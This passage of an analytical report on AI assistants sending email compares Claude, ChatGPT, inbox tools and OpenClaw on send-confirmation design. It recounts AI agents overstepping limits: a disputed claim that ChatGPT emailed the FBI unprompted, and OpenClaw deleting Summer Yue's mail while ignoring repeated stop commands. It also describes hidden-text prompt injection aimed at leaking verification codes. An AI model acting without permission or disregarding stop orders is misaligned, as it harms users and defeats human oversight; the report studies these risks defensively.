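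Email also gives outsiders a way to reach the assistant. Engadget says an attacker can hide instructions in a message that Claude can read but the user can't see, such as white text on a white background. The attacker might want Claude to pass on verification codes for the user's other accounts. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks with hidden instructions succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. The result is encouraging, but the tests used Claude Code rather than the Gmail connector. Even with approvals bypassed and no further safeguards, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, so most of the protection came from the models, and the test can't show much about what auto mode's check adds.

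If the check blocks an email, Claude looks for another route. The obvious one is to save a draft for the user, as under the old draft-only design. The connector has a tool for this, but Anthropic does not say whether Claude uses it after a block. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic describes a similar fallback for Claude in Chrome but gives no numbers.

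Anthropic warns on the Gmail help page that the check "can miss risky actions", and gives more specific advice for the browser in its Chrome guide. For work with real consequences, including work involving money, important files or "messages sent as you", Anthropic advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider switching back to manual approval.

Anthropic protects money in the browser much more firmly than it protects messages. In every mode, Claude in Chrome may not make purchases or financial transactions, and it may not enter sensitive information into a website without explicit permission. Neither rule covers sending messages. Users have to read the advice on permissions and act on it, and those who never read a permissions guide are the most likely to keep the default.

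### The controls that remain

Users can still get the confirmation back in several ways, which differ mostly in how many other prompts come with it.

Manual mode is the broadest option, because Claude asks before each action. In the Chrome side panel, users switch to it from a menu in the chat box, and the panel remembers the choice for future sessions. Anthropic doesn't say whether the other apps remember it, and a user who had to reselect Manual each time would eventually forget. Manual mode also brings back approvals for actions that matter much less than sending, such as creating a calendar event. Someone who has just approved a dozen of those may pay less attention when the prompt for an email appears.

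The menu also offers "Skip all approvals", which lets Claude act without asking and without automatic review. Anthropic recommends it only for people who completely trust everything involved in the task, including the connectors. An inbox rarely meets that standard, because anyone can send email to it.

A narrower option is to set individual tools to "Always ask". Of the Gmail connector's 24 tools, only "send_message", "reply" and "forward" deliver text to someone else. Setting those three to "Always ask" should make Claude request confirmation for every outgoing email, while leaving the other 21, such as searching and labelling, in auto mode. Changing only "send_message" would probably leave replies unconfirmed, and replies are likely to be most of what an assistant sends.

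This is the best available setting for someone who wants to read their mail before it goes out. It asks only about sends, so the prompts are few and each one concerns something the user can judge. As with any "Always ask" setting, scheduled tasks may stall. Anthropic qualifies its advice with "if that option is available" and does not say where it is missing.

Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts have the most control. According to Anthropic, they can set each tool, or a whole category of tools, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and members can't override the choice. Tools set to "Needs approval" still require it in auto mode. A company can therefore let Claude search and label mail without asking, but require an employee to approve every message before Claude sends it.

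Enterprise owners can also set limits by role. When the role and organisation-wide settings differ, Claude applies the stricter one. A company could let Claude send email for sales staff without asking, but require trainees to approve before it sends. These limits apply only to members whose role is set to "Custom", so an owner should test the confirmation from a member's account, since their own may behave differently.

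On Pro and Max plans, only the user can require confirmation before Claude sends an email, and a user who doesn't know that the default has changed has little reason to look for the setting.

### Mis-sent email

The press coverage of the Gmail feature does not identify any email that Claude sent wrongly. Engadget says the risks it lists have happened, but the only incident it describes involves a different assistant, OpenClaw, which deleted a researcher's mail. Tom's Guide cites researchers who found a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension that could let rogue extensions read a user's data and act in their accounts. It raises the concern that a rogue extension could ask Claude to send email, but does not report that anyone has exploited the flaw.

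This is weak evidence that Claude's sends have gone well. Most of the coverage appeared within days of the launch, when few people had used the feature and those who had were approving each message unless they had changed the setting. The period since late October matters more, but even in that period a wrong date or a tactless reply usually leads to a private apology, and neither the sender nor the recipient has much reason to tell a journalist.

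## ChatGPT: permission levels for sending email, and one disputed message

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could send email, as a research preview in January 2025, about nineteen months before Claude could send email from Gmail. Operator used a web browser by reading the screen and clicking buttons, so it could open a user's webmail, write a message and press Send. OpenAI designed it to ask before sending and required the user to stay at the screen while it worked on an email site. Since then, OpenAI has moved sending into ChatGPT itself, encouraged users to step away while some tasks run, and let some users turn off the confirmation. As far as OpenAI's documents show, ChatGPT still asks by default.

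### Operator asked first and made users watch

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Sending an email, making a payment and deleting a calendar event all required safeguards such as explicit confirmation. Operator refused some tasks outright, including buying and selling shares.

The programmer Simon Willison published part of Operator's instructions in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. They required Operator to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with effects outside the browser, including sending a message, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a shopping cart. For an email, Operator would therefore ask once, after finishing the draft. In OpenAI's example, Operator reports that it has drafted a request for a password reset and asks whether to send it.

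This design's weakness was that it relied on the model to ask. On a test set of 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. A permission attached to the send function doesn't depend on the model to ask.

OpenAI also measured how often the model made mistakes without any safeguards. In 100 tasks like those OpenAI expected from users, the model made 13 errors, 8 of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other 5 were harder to undo or possibly serious. One was an email to the wrong recipient, and another was a medication reminder with the wrong date.

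OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain the calculation. The figure is close to the 92%, which suggests that OpenAI assumed users would catch every mistake Operator showed them. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If Operator's users had caught mistakes at that rate, confirmations would have stopped about 12.5% of them. At the 45% rate that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers achieved with a conventional prompt, confirmations would have stopped about 41%. Neither group was checking email drafts, so these estimates are rough, but they show how much the 90% depends on the user.

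On email sites, Operator also had a watch mode. Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, because OpenAI was worried that it might share sensitive information by accident. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the same supervision applied to financial services. OpenAI kept both the confirmations and watch mode for email when it moved Operator to a newer model, o3, in May 2025.

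Watch mode made it more likely that someone would see a mistake, but it removed most of the reason for delegating email. One early user quoted by Futurism called Operator "simply too slow", but was also annoyed that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to, so the complaint wasn't only about too many questions.

### How sending moved into the chat window

ChatGPT could only read from connected Google and Microsoft apps until 18 March 2026, when an update let it make changes in them, according to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Gets Write Access to Google and Microsoft Productivity Apps*. It could then send email through Outlook, edit documents and schedule meetings. The article is a secondary source for the date, and it mentions sending email through Outlook but not Gmail.

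Some users had already encountered confirmation prompts for other actions. In *Zapier AI Actions in ChatGPT* (2025), a user of Zapier, a service that links apps together, asked in October 2025 whether they had configured something wrong. They said that having to confirm every action made the tool less productive. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, another user described repeatedly approving the same kind of update to a Notion database. They asked for an option to always allow one specific action, or to allow bulk updates for 30 minutes.

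Neither thread concerns email, and the Notion user described the updates as low-risk. Someone who wants to stop confirming changes to a project's status may still want to review a message to a client before it is sent. The Notion user's request was also narrower than "Always allow" for a whole app, because it would have left confirmations in place for everything else.

On 5 June, ChatGPT's X account announced that users could send email directly from the writing blocks that hold its drafts, TheWinCentral reported. The feature worked on the web, through Gmail or Outlook. iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT's new send email feature* described the old routine of copying the text, pasting it into Gmail or Outlook, reviewing it and pressing Send. With the new feature, the message went out after the user approved it. In *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, Barlow (2026)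 was held up by attachments, not by the approval step.

A send confirmation is probably least disruptive here. The user has asked for one message and worked on the text, and approving it replaces several steps they used to do by hand. It's harder to justify interrupting someone who has left an agent working on a longer job, and OpenAI spent the summer adding features for such jobs.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that asks users to approve important actions, on 9 July. On 20 August, the Mac app gained a plugin that can send texts through Apple Messages. By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve both the message and the recipients. From 25 August, Plus and Pro users could set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives. These tasks pause at any action that needs approval until the user reviews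 it, so a reply to a supplier could wait all night.

The same August update let ChatGPT Work use some websites that require sign-in. In its announcement, OpenAI invited users to "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working", which is nearly the opposite of watch mode. OpenAI also promised that ChatGPT would always ask before consequential actions, such as payments and reservations. The announcement doesn't mention email sites, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still pauses there when the user leaves.

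On 29 September OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on personal agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do on its own. A dot can bring results back for review, but how often it does so depends partly on what the user has allowed. A month later OpenAI added text messaging, but a dot can text only its owner. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, a model whose conversations OpenAI monitors for signs that an agent has misunderstood its instructions. If this automated monitoring finds a possible case, it may pause or stop the conversation so that the user can decide what to do.

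### The four permission levels

When a user connects Gmail to ChatGPT, OpenAI requests a Google permission that covers reading, composing and sending email, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included*. The permission allows everything except permanently deleting messages without first moving them to the trash. Google will therefore accept any email ChatGPT sends, so whether ChatGPT asks for confirmation first depends on OpenAI's settings.

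OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels. The table shows what each probably means for email.

| Level | Reading the inbox | Sending an email | Where users can choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks | ChatGPT asks | Standard menus, where available |
| Allow read actions | No question | ChatGPT asks | Standard menus, where available |
| Allow low-risk actions (the default) | No question | ChatGPT probably asks, or refuses | Standard menus, where available |
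| Allow all actions | No question | Probably no question | Only for some individual apps or accounts |

"Allow low-risk actions" applies unless a setting for the account, workspace, app or connection overrides it. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the same default.

OpenAI does not say outright whether sending an email counts as low-risk. According to its help page, an action may need additional review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo, and sending an email is the first example listed. The release notes for 14 September are more direct, describing a request to email a training plan to a running partner as a sensitive action, which ChatGPT does not take by default without asking.

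Together, these statements make it likely that ChatGPT asks by default before sending email. But OpenAI's wording allows exceptions. The examples "can include" sending an email, and higher-risk actions "may require confirmation or be denied". OpenAI doesn't say whether some emails, such as a two-word reply to a colleague, could count as low-risk. A user who needs to be certain would do better to choose "Allow read actions", under which ChatGPT asks before making any change.

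An earlier version for workplaces used clearer language. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* (2026) release notes record that on 8 June, administrators gained a choice between "Always ask", "Any changes" and "Important actions". Under "Important actions", the default, ChatGPT asked before actions that could have a significant effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to reverse. The criteria for additional review today are nearly the same. By September the labels had changed, and "Important actions" had most likely become "Allow low-risk actions", which names the actions ChatGPT takes without asking rather than those it asks about.

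The earlier version had a fourth option, "Never ask". In some workspaces, administrators could select it only for a specific app and not as the general default, according to OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, a July copy of its administrator guide with a Malay title. "Allow all actions", the apparent successor to "Never ask", has the same limit. The standard menus for a whole account or workspace don't offer it, but users and administrators may find it in an individual app's settings, and users may find it for a single connected account.

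Users can also choose something similar on the approval card, which describes the proposed action and offers buttons such as "Deny" and "Allow once". On some personal accounts, the card also includes "Always allow". OpenAI doesn't offer that button for actions that require additional safety review, and it lists sending email as an action that may need such review. "Always allow" may therefore never appear on the card for an email, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it does.

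The scope of "Allow all actions" is also unclear. OpenAI says this level lets ChatGPT perform supported actions without further prompts, which on a plain reading includes sending email. But it also says that a saved approval doesn't override its safety protections, and that ChatGPT may deny a sensitive action without showing a card.

OpenAI is much clearer about money than about messages. When a user trades shares through a plugin, each transaction needs its own confirmation, and OpenAI states that a saved permission doesn't amount to standing permission to trade, a promise it doesn't make about sending messages.

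For apps that support it, workplace administrators can also choose which functions ChatGPT may use, so they could allow it to create drafts but not send them. They also choose what happens when OpenAI adds functions later. If an administrator allows all new actions, a tool approved for reading could gain the ability to send. Workspace Agents, a separate product for companies, follows settings chosen by whoever built the agent, so a colleague may have configured the send confirmation in the assistant an employee uses.

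The September change to the default for health data is the clearest case of OpenAI citing users' choices as a reason to ask less often. New connections to health data now follow the user's general setting, so for most people who haven't changed their settings, ChatGPT can read the data without asking. OpenAI justified this by reporting that more than 70% of Health users already allowed it. That is good evidence that people dislike being asked before ChatGPT reads something they have deliberately connected, but weak evidence about sending. OpenAI kept the confirmation for emails containing the same data, and it has published no comparable figure for how many people turn off email confirmation.

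### The email to the FBI

In September 2026, a claim spread on X that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a user's Gmail account without consent. The claim came from a Reddit user, and Katie Miller drew attention to it on X. According to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, the original Reddit post has since disappeared, though screenshots survive. The newspaper said it could not verify the claim.

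One screenshot appears to show the user questioning ChatGPT afterwards. In it, ChatGPT reportedly replies that it searched the connected Gmail account for FBI contacts, wrote and sent an email, and received confirmation from Gmail. It admits that the user hadn't given it permission to share anything outside the platform, and says it won't send or change anything else without an explicit instruction. The Reddit user complained that they had no warning and no chance to proofread.

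ChatGPT had been able to send from Gmail since June, so one person was wrong to dismiss the story on the grounds that it can only chat. A better reason for doubt is that the evidence consists of ChatGPT's own account of what it did. Chatbots often apologise for things they haven't done when accused, and a screenshot is easy to fake. A copy in the Sent folder would be much stronger evidence, but Hindustan Times doesn't report that anyone produced one or that OpenAI responded.

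If the email did go out, the user must have connected Gmail with the ability to send. The simplest explanation for the missing confirmation is that the user had chosen "Allow all actions" for Gmail, or had clicked "Always allow" on an earlier card if ChatGPT offered it for sending. A user who made either choice weeks earlier could have forgotten it and sincerely felt that ChatGPT had acted without permission.

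Under the default setting, ChatGPT should have asked before sending, based on what OpenAI says elsewhere about sending email. The email could then have gone out only if ChatGPT wrongly treated it as low-risk, the confirmation step failed, or the user approved a card without registering what it said. The last possibility contradicts the user's account, but many participants in the approval-fatigue experiments approved things they shouldn't have. In a workplace account, an administrator might have removed the confirmation step without the user knowing.

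None of these settings would explain why ChatGPT wrote to the FBI. "Allow all actions" lets ChatGPT act without asking first, but it doesn't instruct it to contact anyone. The user's earlier requests would help explain the email, but Hindustan Times doesn't describe them. Until someone produces the message or the full conversation, the claim can't count as a confirmed case of harm from an unsupervised send. A user would need to keep those records to prove such a case.

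### An afternoon without checking email

A reporter's test better documents how ChatGPT handles email while its user is away. For TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, Eric Hal Schwartz used one of the new tasks triggered by incoming Gmail messages. TechRadar also published the article in Spanish as *Cerré mi bandeja de entrada y esperé a ver cómo se desarrollaba*.

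Schwartz let every new message start the task instead of filtering by sender or subject. He told ChatGPT to alert him when an email required him to do something or came from a relative, and to draft a reply. He later added that each alert should explain in one sentence who was writing and what they might need, and that ChatGPT must not reply without his input, and then he closed Gmail.

He had therefore delegated deciding which messages deserved his attention and writing first drafts, but kept the decision to send. OpenAI's settings would probably have made ChatGPT ask before sending anyway, but his instruction did not call for it to send anything.

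ChatGPT interrupted Schwartz three times that afternoon. The first alert, about two hours in, was about a message from his bank that turned out not to need a reply. The second was about a message from a relative. ChatGPT had drafted a short answer that covered the main points, and Schwartz added a little and sent it within minutes of the alert.

The third alert was about a schedule change for an event Schwartz had bought tickets to. It was useful because the change affected his other plans that day and he had to tell other people. But ChatGPT's suggested reply left that out. The ticket seller's email probably didn't mention those people, so, as with the warehouse's holiday, only the user was likely to notice the gap.

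When he later looked through his inbox, he found two other emails that he might have wanted to see sooner. Neither needed an immediate reply, and he reported no harm. A send confirmation can't catch this kind of error, because ChatGPT decided that incoming emails weren't important and never proposed sending anything.

The test lasted one afternoon and involved one journalist writing about the feature, so he was probably more careful with his instructions than most users. He advised others to start with a short trial, check the first few runs for missed messages, and have ChatGPT summarise what each email requires before letting it do more.

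## Inbox tools: drafts that wait and replies that go out on their own

Schwartz had to tell ChatGPT to draft replies and leave the sending to him. Companies that sell inbox tools either make that choice themselves or turn it into a setting. Fyxer promises in its *FAQ* that its assistant never sends an email or books a meeting without the user's review. Inbox Zero follows rules the user describes in plain English. It saves automatic replies as drafts but also lets a rule send email. Jace (2026) keeps auto-send off until the user switches it on. Sensbot's *Auto Reply Configuration* has one switch between drafting and sending. According to Weav's *Email settings*, a confidence score determines whether each message is drafted or sent.

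| Product | Whose mail it answers | Where a finished reply goes | How a user gets auto-send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fyxer | One person's | The drafts folder | Not available |
| Inbox Zero | One person's | The drafts folder | Add a "Send replies" action to a rule |
| Jace | One person's | The drafts folder | Switch it on for a label, after a warning, or in an automated "Flow" |
| Sensbot | A company's support desk | Drafts or straight out, depending on the switch | Turn off saving as drafts |
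| Weav | A company's customers | A colleague, drafts or straight out, depending on the score | Probably on already, at the default threshold |

The tools that send most freely are those that answer a company's customers. My AskAI's *Email assistant* goes furthest, replying directly without creating drafts, though only to the first email in a thread. Someone who writes to a support address about a late parcel may half expect an automatic answer, unlike a supplier who writes to a person they know.

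Lindy, a maker of AI assistants, says of its email drafting feature that "Nothing goes out without your approval." But customers who build their own agents with Lindy can turn confirmation on or off for each action that affects the outside world, including sending email, according to Lindy's *Human in Loop*. Sensbot tells new customers to leave the default settings alone but does not say whether confirmation is on by default.

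Draft-only tools can also lead to duplicate emails. Fyxer warns that a draft already sent from a phone can still look unsent on a laptop, so a user may send it twice.

### How Weav decides what to send

When a customer emails a business, Weav gives the conversation to the business's chosen email agent, unless another agent already has it. It skips notifications, internal mail and emails with neither text nor an attachment. For everything else, the model writes a reply and produces a confidence score.

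Weav then compares the score with its thresholds. If the score is below a "safety floor", or the message meets one of the shop's escalation rules, the conversation goes to a person. If the score is above the floor but below the shop's auto-send threshold, the reply waits as a draft for a colleague to edit and send. If it reaches the threshold, Weav sends the reply to the customer without anyone at the shop reading it.

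The shop sets the threshold with a slider that runs from "Low confidence", where most replies go out automatically, to "Very high confidence", where most become drafts. The last position, "Never auto-send", turns the feature off. Weav labels "High confidence" the conservative default, so a shop that assigns an agent and changes nothing else has probably turned on auto-send for some of its mail.

Weav advises new customers to start at High or Very high, review the drafts for a week, and move to Medium only after the quality is consistently strong. But the drafts people review that week are the ones that scored too low to send. The high-scoring replies have already gone out, and people see them only if they check the sent mail. Good low-scoring drafts suggest that the sent replies are even better only if the score ranks replies correctly, which the shop doesn't yet know. A week on "Never auto-send"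 would be a better trial because a person would see every reply the model wrote.

Weav does not explain how it computes the score, so a shop can't tell from the score whether high-scoring replies are right 99% of the time or 90%. The shop could find out by reading a sample of replies at each score level and counting the mistakes.

Even a perfectly accurate score would leave out what a mistake costs. Suppose two replies each have a 5% chance of being wrong. One gives the shop's opening hours, and an error costs about $5 in goodwill. The other quotes a price for a bulk order, and an error costs $2,000. The expected loss is $0.25 for the first and $100 for the second, yet both go out because they have the same score. If a colleague who catches 80% of errors spends $0.25 of time on each, reviewing the price saves $80, while reviewing the opening hours saves only $0.20, less than the review costs.

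Escalation rules can cover part of this, because the shop can send every question about bulk prices to a person, but they only cover risks somebody thought to list. A score also can't reflect facts the model lacks, such as the warehouse's holiday.

Inbox Zero uses confidence scores for a safer purpose. Its "Draft confidence" setting controls only whether the assistant writes a draft when it is unsure how to respond, so a wrong score leaves the user with a poor draft to delete or a reply to write from scratch.

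### Who asks for auto-send

Some users ask for automatic replies. On the public request board of HighLevel, a marketing platform, Lange asks in *Automated Email response* for an AI that answers incoming email "directly or after approval", and expects it to save businesses a great deal of time. HighLevel has marked the idea as in progress, and another commenter dates the first such suggestion to June 2023. On AppSumo, a software marketplace, a customer asks in *Can we add conditions?* whether a tool can reply to every email that meets set conditions without manual approval "one by one". The customer also wants to limit replies to emails with particular keywords, and asks whether there is a setting to choose between the two modes.

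Neither of them asks for the approval step to disappear for everyone. Both want the option.

Other users ask for the reverse. Fin, Intercom's support assistant, can already resolve conversations without a person. Intercom's *Fin AI* (2026), a forum post from April, asks for a mode that drafts email replies for human review, because a wrong reply is much harder to take back by email than in live chat. The post had drawn 17 views and no replies, so it shows little about how many customers agree. But at least one vendor has moved in that direction. In *CX Assist*, Mirshekar announced a "Drafts Mode" that lets customers of that support tool review replies before they go out.

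A list of 19 requests on Inbox Zero's public board includes none for auto-send. The closest request is for the assistant to draft a follow-up automatically when nobody has answered. The lack of auto-send requests is limited evidence of low demand, because Inbox Zero's rules can already send email, so users who want auto-send have little reason to request it.

Opinion in general forums leans against unsupervised sending. On Indie Hackers, a site for people building small software businesses, some commenters were comfortable with AI answering meeting requests, while others did not trust it at all. A poster on Product Hunt, where companies launch new software, lets AI archive newsletters because that is reversible, but would "NEVER" let it send to other people. A writer for Knowlify, after experimenting with AI on their own email, was willing to let an agent draft replies "but never send". These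 are a handful of people who like to discuss software, and most were predicting how they would feel. Accounts from people who had used auto-send for months would be better evidence, but they are hard to find.

Vendors describe the demand more confidently. The email app Superhuman asked its customers "what if you didn't even need to hit send?" and promised follow-ups that would go out by themselves. When Messina posted the plan on Product Hunt, one reply singled out the automatic drafts as the exciting part. Shortwave, another email app, headlined a January 2026 release "Fully automate your email," but its *Changelog* describes a feature that drafts replies when emails arrive.

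Superhuman's newer features leave the last step to the user. In November 2026, the company launched an assistant that works in the background. *Superhuman unveils personal AI assistant and expands Go across entire suite* (Dotson, 2026) describes it as acting with the user's approval.

In *Introducing: Auto Drafts 2.0*, Vohra reports that Superhuman users send 40% of its automatic drafts within a day and send 60% unedited. Vohra doesn't say what the 60% is a share of. AI Central's *The Agentic Mailroom* takes it to mean 60% of the drafts sent within a day, so that 24% of all drafts went out unchanged in that time. If that is right, a version of Superhuman that sent every draft immediately would have sent about three messages that users edited, delayed or never sent for every one they sent unchanged within a day.

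Some of those unsent drafts may have been good answers to emails the user dealt with by phone, and the numbers come from the company selling the feature. Still, they are very different from the 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, which suggests that users often make a real decision about whether to send an email draft. Figures on how many customers turn on auto-send would be stronger evidence, but none of these vendors appears to publish any.

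### Vendors who keep the click

Some vendors make send confirmation their selling point. AssistantAI, a service for lawyers, accountants and other professionals, holds every draft until the customer approves it. In *AI Email Management* (Bosard, 2026), its founder stresses that customers can't switch this step off, and points to professional rules that require lawyers to supervise work done with technology and brokers to supervise correspondence with the public. This is a vendor's reading of the law, but a record of who approved each message would clearly be useful to a broker who has to account for it.

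AssistantAI's guarantee is weaker than that of a draft-only design in one respect. The service requests permission from Google or Microsoft to send email, and its own software handles the customer's approval, so a fault in that software could send a message the customer hasn't approved.

In *Why Your AI Assistant Should Never Send an Email Without Asking*, Appelgren (2026) argues on behalf of TendBot, a drafting assistant, that auto-send saves little time, because writing an email from scratch takes ten minutes and approving a good draft takes ten seconds. Neither number comes from a measurement. But Vohra claims that Superhuman's drafts save nine minutes each even though users still click to send, and ten seconds is about 2% of that. Checking a price or a date properly takes longer than ten seconds, but a user who skips that check is taking a risk more than saving time.

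Appelgren also lists things a model may not know, such as that a client has just lost a big deal, or that the user is being brief on purpose to prompt a phone call. In TechCrunch's test of Superhuman, as AI Central relays it, one draft agreed to a meeting after midnight, and after a correction the assistant began declining similar times. With auto-send, the other party would have received the acceptance before anyone could correct it.

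The argument for send confirmation is weakest when nobody is there to approve the drafts. Bosard says that if a customer is offline for a weekend, the drafts wait. A client with an urgent question on Friday evening might prefer an imperfect answer to waiting.

Sensbot's *Why your AI should draft the reply, not send it* argues for drafting first, even though Sensbot sells the option to turn drafting off. Its reason is that each customer sees only their own email, so an unsupervised assistant can send the same wrong price all weekend before anyone complains.

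### A hundred good drafts

A compromise between these positions is for the user to approve every message at first, then give up approval for one kind of message at a time. Action Plan's *How do I automate my email with AI — safely?* suggests that after weeks of perfect meeting confirmations, the user might let those go out automatically, while messages about money or from upset customers still go to the user. Action Plan is in private preview, so this is more a plan than an established practice. Nylas, whose software connects other companies' programs to mailboxes, gives developers a stricter test. The agent should only draft for at least 14 days, and a single reply that would have been wrong means it isn't ready. Developers should then compare what it would send with what a person would approve, across at least 100 real messages.

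A perfect score on 100 messages is weak evidence about rare mistakes. If each draft has a probability p of being bad, the chance of seeing no bad drafts in n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible p, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%. For long runs, that is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean drafts, the error rate could still be near 3%, which would mean more than one bad email a day for someone who sends 40.

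The table shows how slowly the limit falls. The last column gives the chance that an assistant that gets one draft in 200 wrong would produce a run that long without a mistake.

| Clean drafts in a row | Error rate could still be as high as | Chance of passing at one bad draft in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost none |

The true rate may be far below the limit. But a user who sends five meeting confirmations a day would take about four months to reach 600, and would send only 70 in a 14-day trial.

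The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every bad draft. Approval fatigue can make users miss errors during the trial, just as it does with ordinary confirmations, so a draft sent unedited was not necessarily correct. If the reviewer catches 45% of bad drafts, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with a conventional prompt, the error rate could still be nearly 7% after 100 drafts with no detected mistake. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the error rate could be as high as about 22%.

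Serious errors tend to come from unusual messages, and a two-week trial may not include any. The assistant may also change after the trial. Shortwave moved some of its plans to new models on 6 January 2026 and upgraded again on 27 February, so an error-free trial in January would have tested a model that some customers no longer had in March.

The better argument for automating one narrow category of email first is that it limits the damage from a mistake. A hundred good meeting confirmations don't prove that the next one will be right, but the worst likely outcome is that somebody turns up at the wrong time. Nylas reasons this way when it reserves full automation for routine mail where a wrong send is recoverable, and excludes anything that commits a company to money, contracts or legal positions.

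Nylas adds limits that the model can't override. The agent can write only to approved addresses, and it stops after 50 messages an hour or 200 a day (5 an hour on its first day). Anyone on the team can halt sending with one switch. A list of approved recipients would stop an email to the FBI, and a cap would shorten Sensbot's weekend of wrong prices, but neither would catch a wrong date in a message to the right person.

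Even a narrow category can also include emails that raise other matters. A supplier might confirm Thursday's meeting and ask in the same email whether the new price is acceptable, and a model that files the message under meetings could reply to both points. Inbox Zero lets a rule match on the sender or subject line, which makes it easier to predict which emails will match, but the question about the price would still get through. Fixed wording handles this problem better. In Missive, a shared inbox for teams, AI-written replies stay as drafts, and the rule that sends automatically uses a canned response. Missive tells users to be careful with that rule because no one reviews the replies, but a canned reply that says only "Thursday is confirmed" can't agree to a price.

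## OpenClaw: an always-on assistant and an instruction to ask first

OpenClaw lets users decide where a finished reply can go, a decision that companies selling inbox tools make themselves. It is a free, open-source assistant that people install on their own computer, link to a model such as Claude, and instruct by text message, usually through WhatsApp or Telegram. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published the first version in November 2025. Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026) traces it back through several earlier names to a small program for relaying WhatsApp messages, which its project page soon described with the words "Send, receive, and auto-reply on WhatsApp." By mid-February 2026, OpenClaw had 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Steinberger had announced that he was joining OpenAI.

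### Why people left it running

Willison says OpenClaw's two main attractions were that users could control their own computer from a phone and have the assistant do things on a schedule. Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Claude Cowork that same February, but they ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open. Many OpenClaw users avoided this problem by running the assistant on a dedicated computer that stayed awake, often a Mac mini.

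An early success helped make the case for letting OpenClaw write to people. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the developer AJ Stuyvenberg had the agent manage emails with car dealers over several days and got $4,200 off the price. A buyer who had to approve every message would have saved some typing but still had to follow the negotiation.

Other uses were more casual. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes a writer who had no pressing need for an assistant, but whose friend advised asking it for help whenever a task came up. The writer was soon listening to its audio updates on a coding project while cooking.

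OpenClaw also acts when nobody has written to it. As of July, it woke the agent every 30 minutes by default, according to its *AGENTS.md template*, a file of starting rules that users can edit. The template suggested checking for urgent email two to four times a day and contacting the user after more than eight hours of silence, though not late at night unless something was urgent. Such an assistant will often have something to send while its user is asleep or busy.

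### What the written rules require

The template also covers outgoing messages, and that rule became looser during 2026. In the 7 July copy, the agent had to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts, before doing anything else that left the machine, and whenever it was uncertain. By 12 October, OpenClaw had moved "sending messages, emails, or posts on their behalf" to the list of things the agent may do freely if the user asked for them. The 25 November copy keeps the newer rule.

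| Situation | July template | October template |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for an email to a supplier | Ask before sending | Send |
| The agent thinks of an email the user didn't request | Ask before sending | Ask before sending |
| The agent wants to delete something the user didn't ask it to delete | Ask | Ask |
| The agent is unsure | Ask | No general rule |

OpenClaw gives no reason for the change in the template. A sensible argument for it is that a user who has just told the agent to write to the supplier has, in one sense, already approved the message, and may feel the agent wasn't listening if it asks whether to send it. But the user hasn't approved the wording, and would learn of a mistake like the 40 pallets only after the message was sent.

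The newer rule also depends on what counts as a request. "Tell the supplier Monday is fine" covers one email, but "Get me a good price on this car" could cover thirty, including one with an offer the buyer would never have made. Under the July wording, the agent would have had to ask before sending each email. OpenClaw made the change at least ten days before Anthropic announced automatic sending as the default for most Claude apps.

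OpenClaw gives more cautious advice to organisations. Its *Delegate architecture* guide describes an agent with its own email address, whose messages are marked as sent on behalf of a named person. In the simpler personal setup, replies come from the user's own account. The guide recommends starting with an agent that only reads and drafts, then letting it send on someone's behalf, and finally letting it work on a schedule without approval for each action.

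Before connecting any account, the organisation should also write a rule that the agent must never send external email without explicit human approval. OpenClaw calls this a "hard block", but the rule is text in files that the model reads, so its protection depends on the model following it.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. On 23 February 2026 she wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting.

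She had been using the agent on a small test inbox for weeks, and it had waited for her approval as instructed. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from some of her other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to."

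Her screenshot, as Willison describes it, shows the agent running commands to move everything older than 15 February to the trash, except messages on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands continued, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended every OpenClaw process on it.

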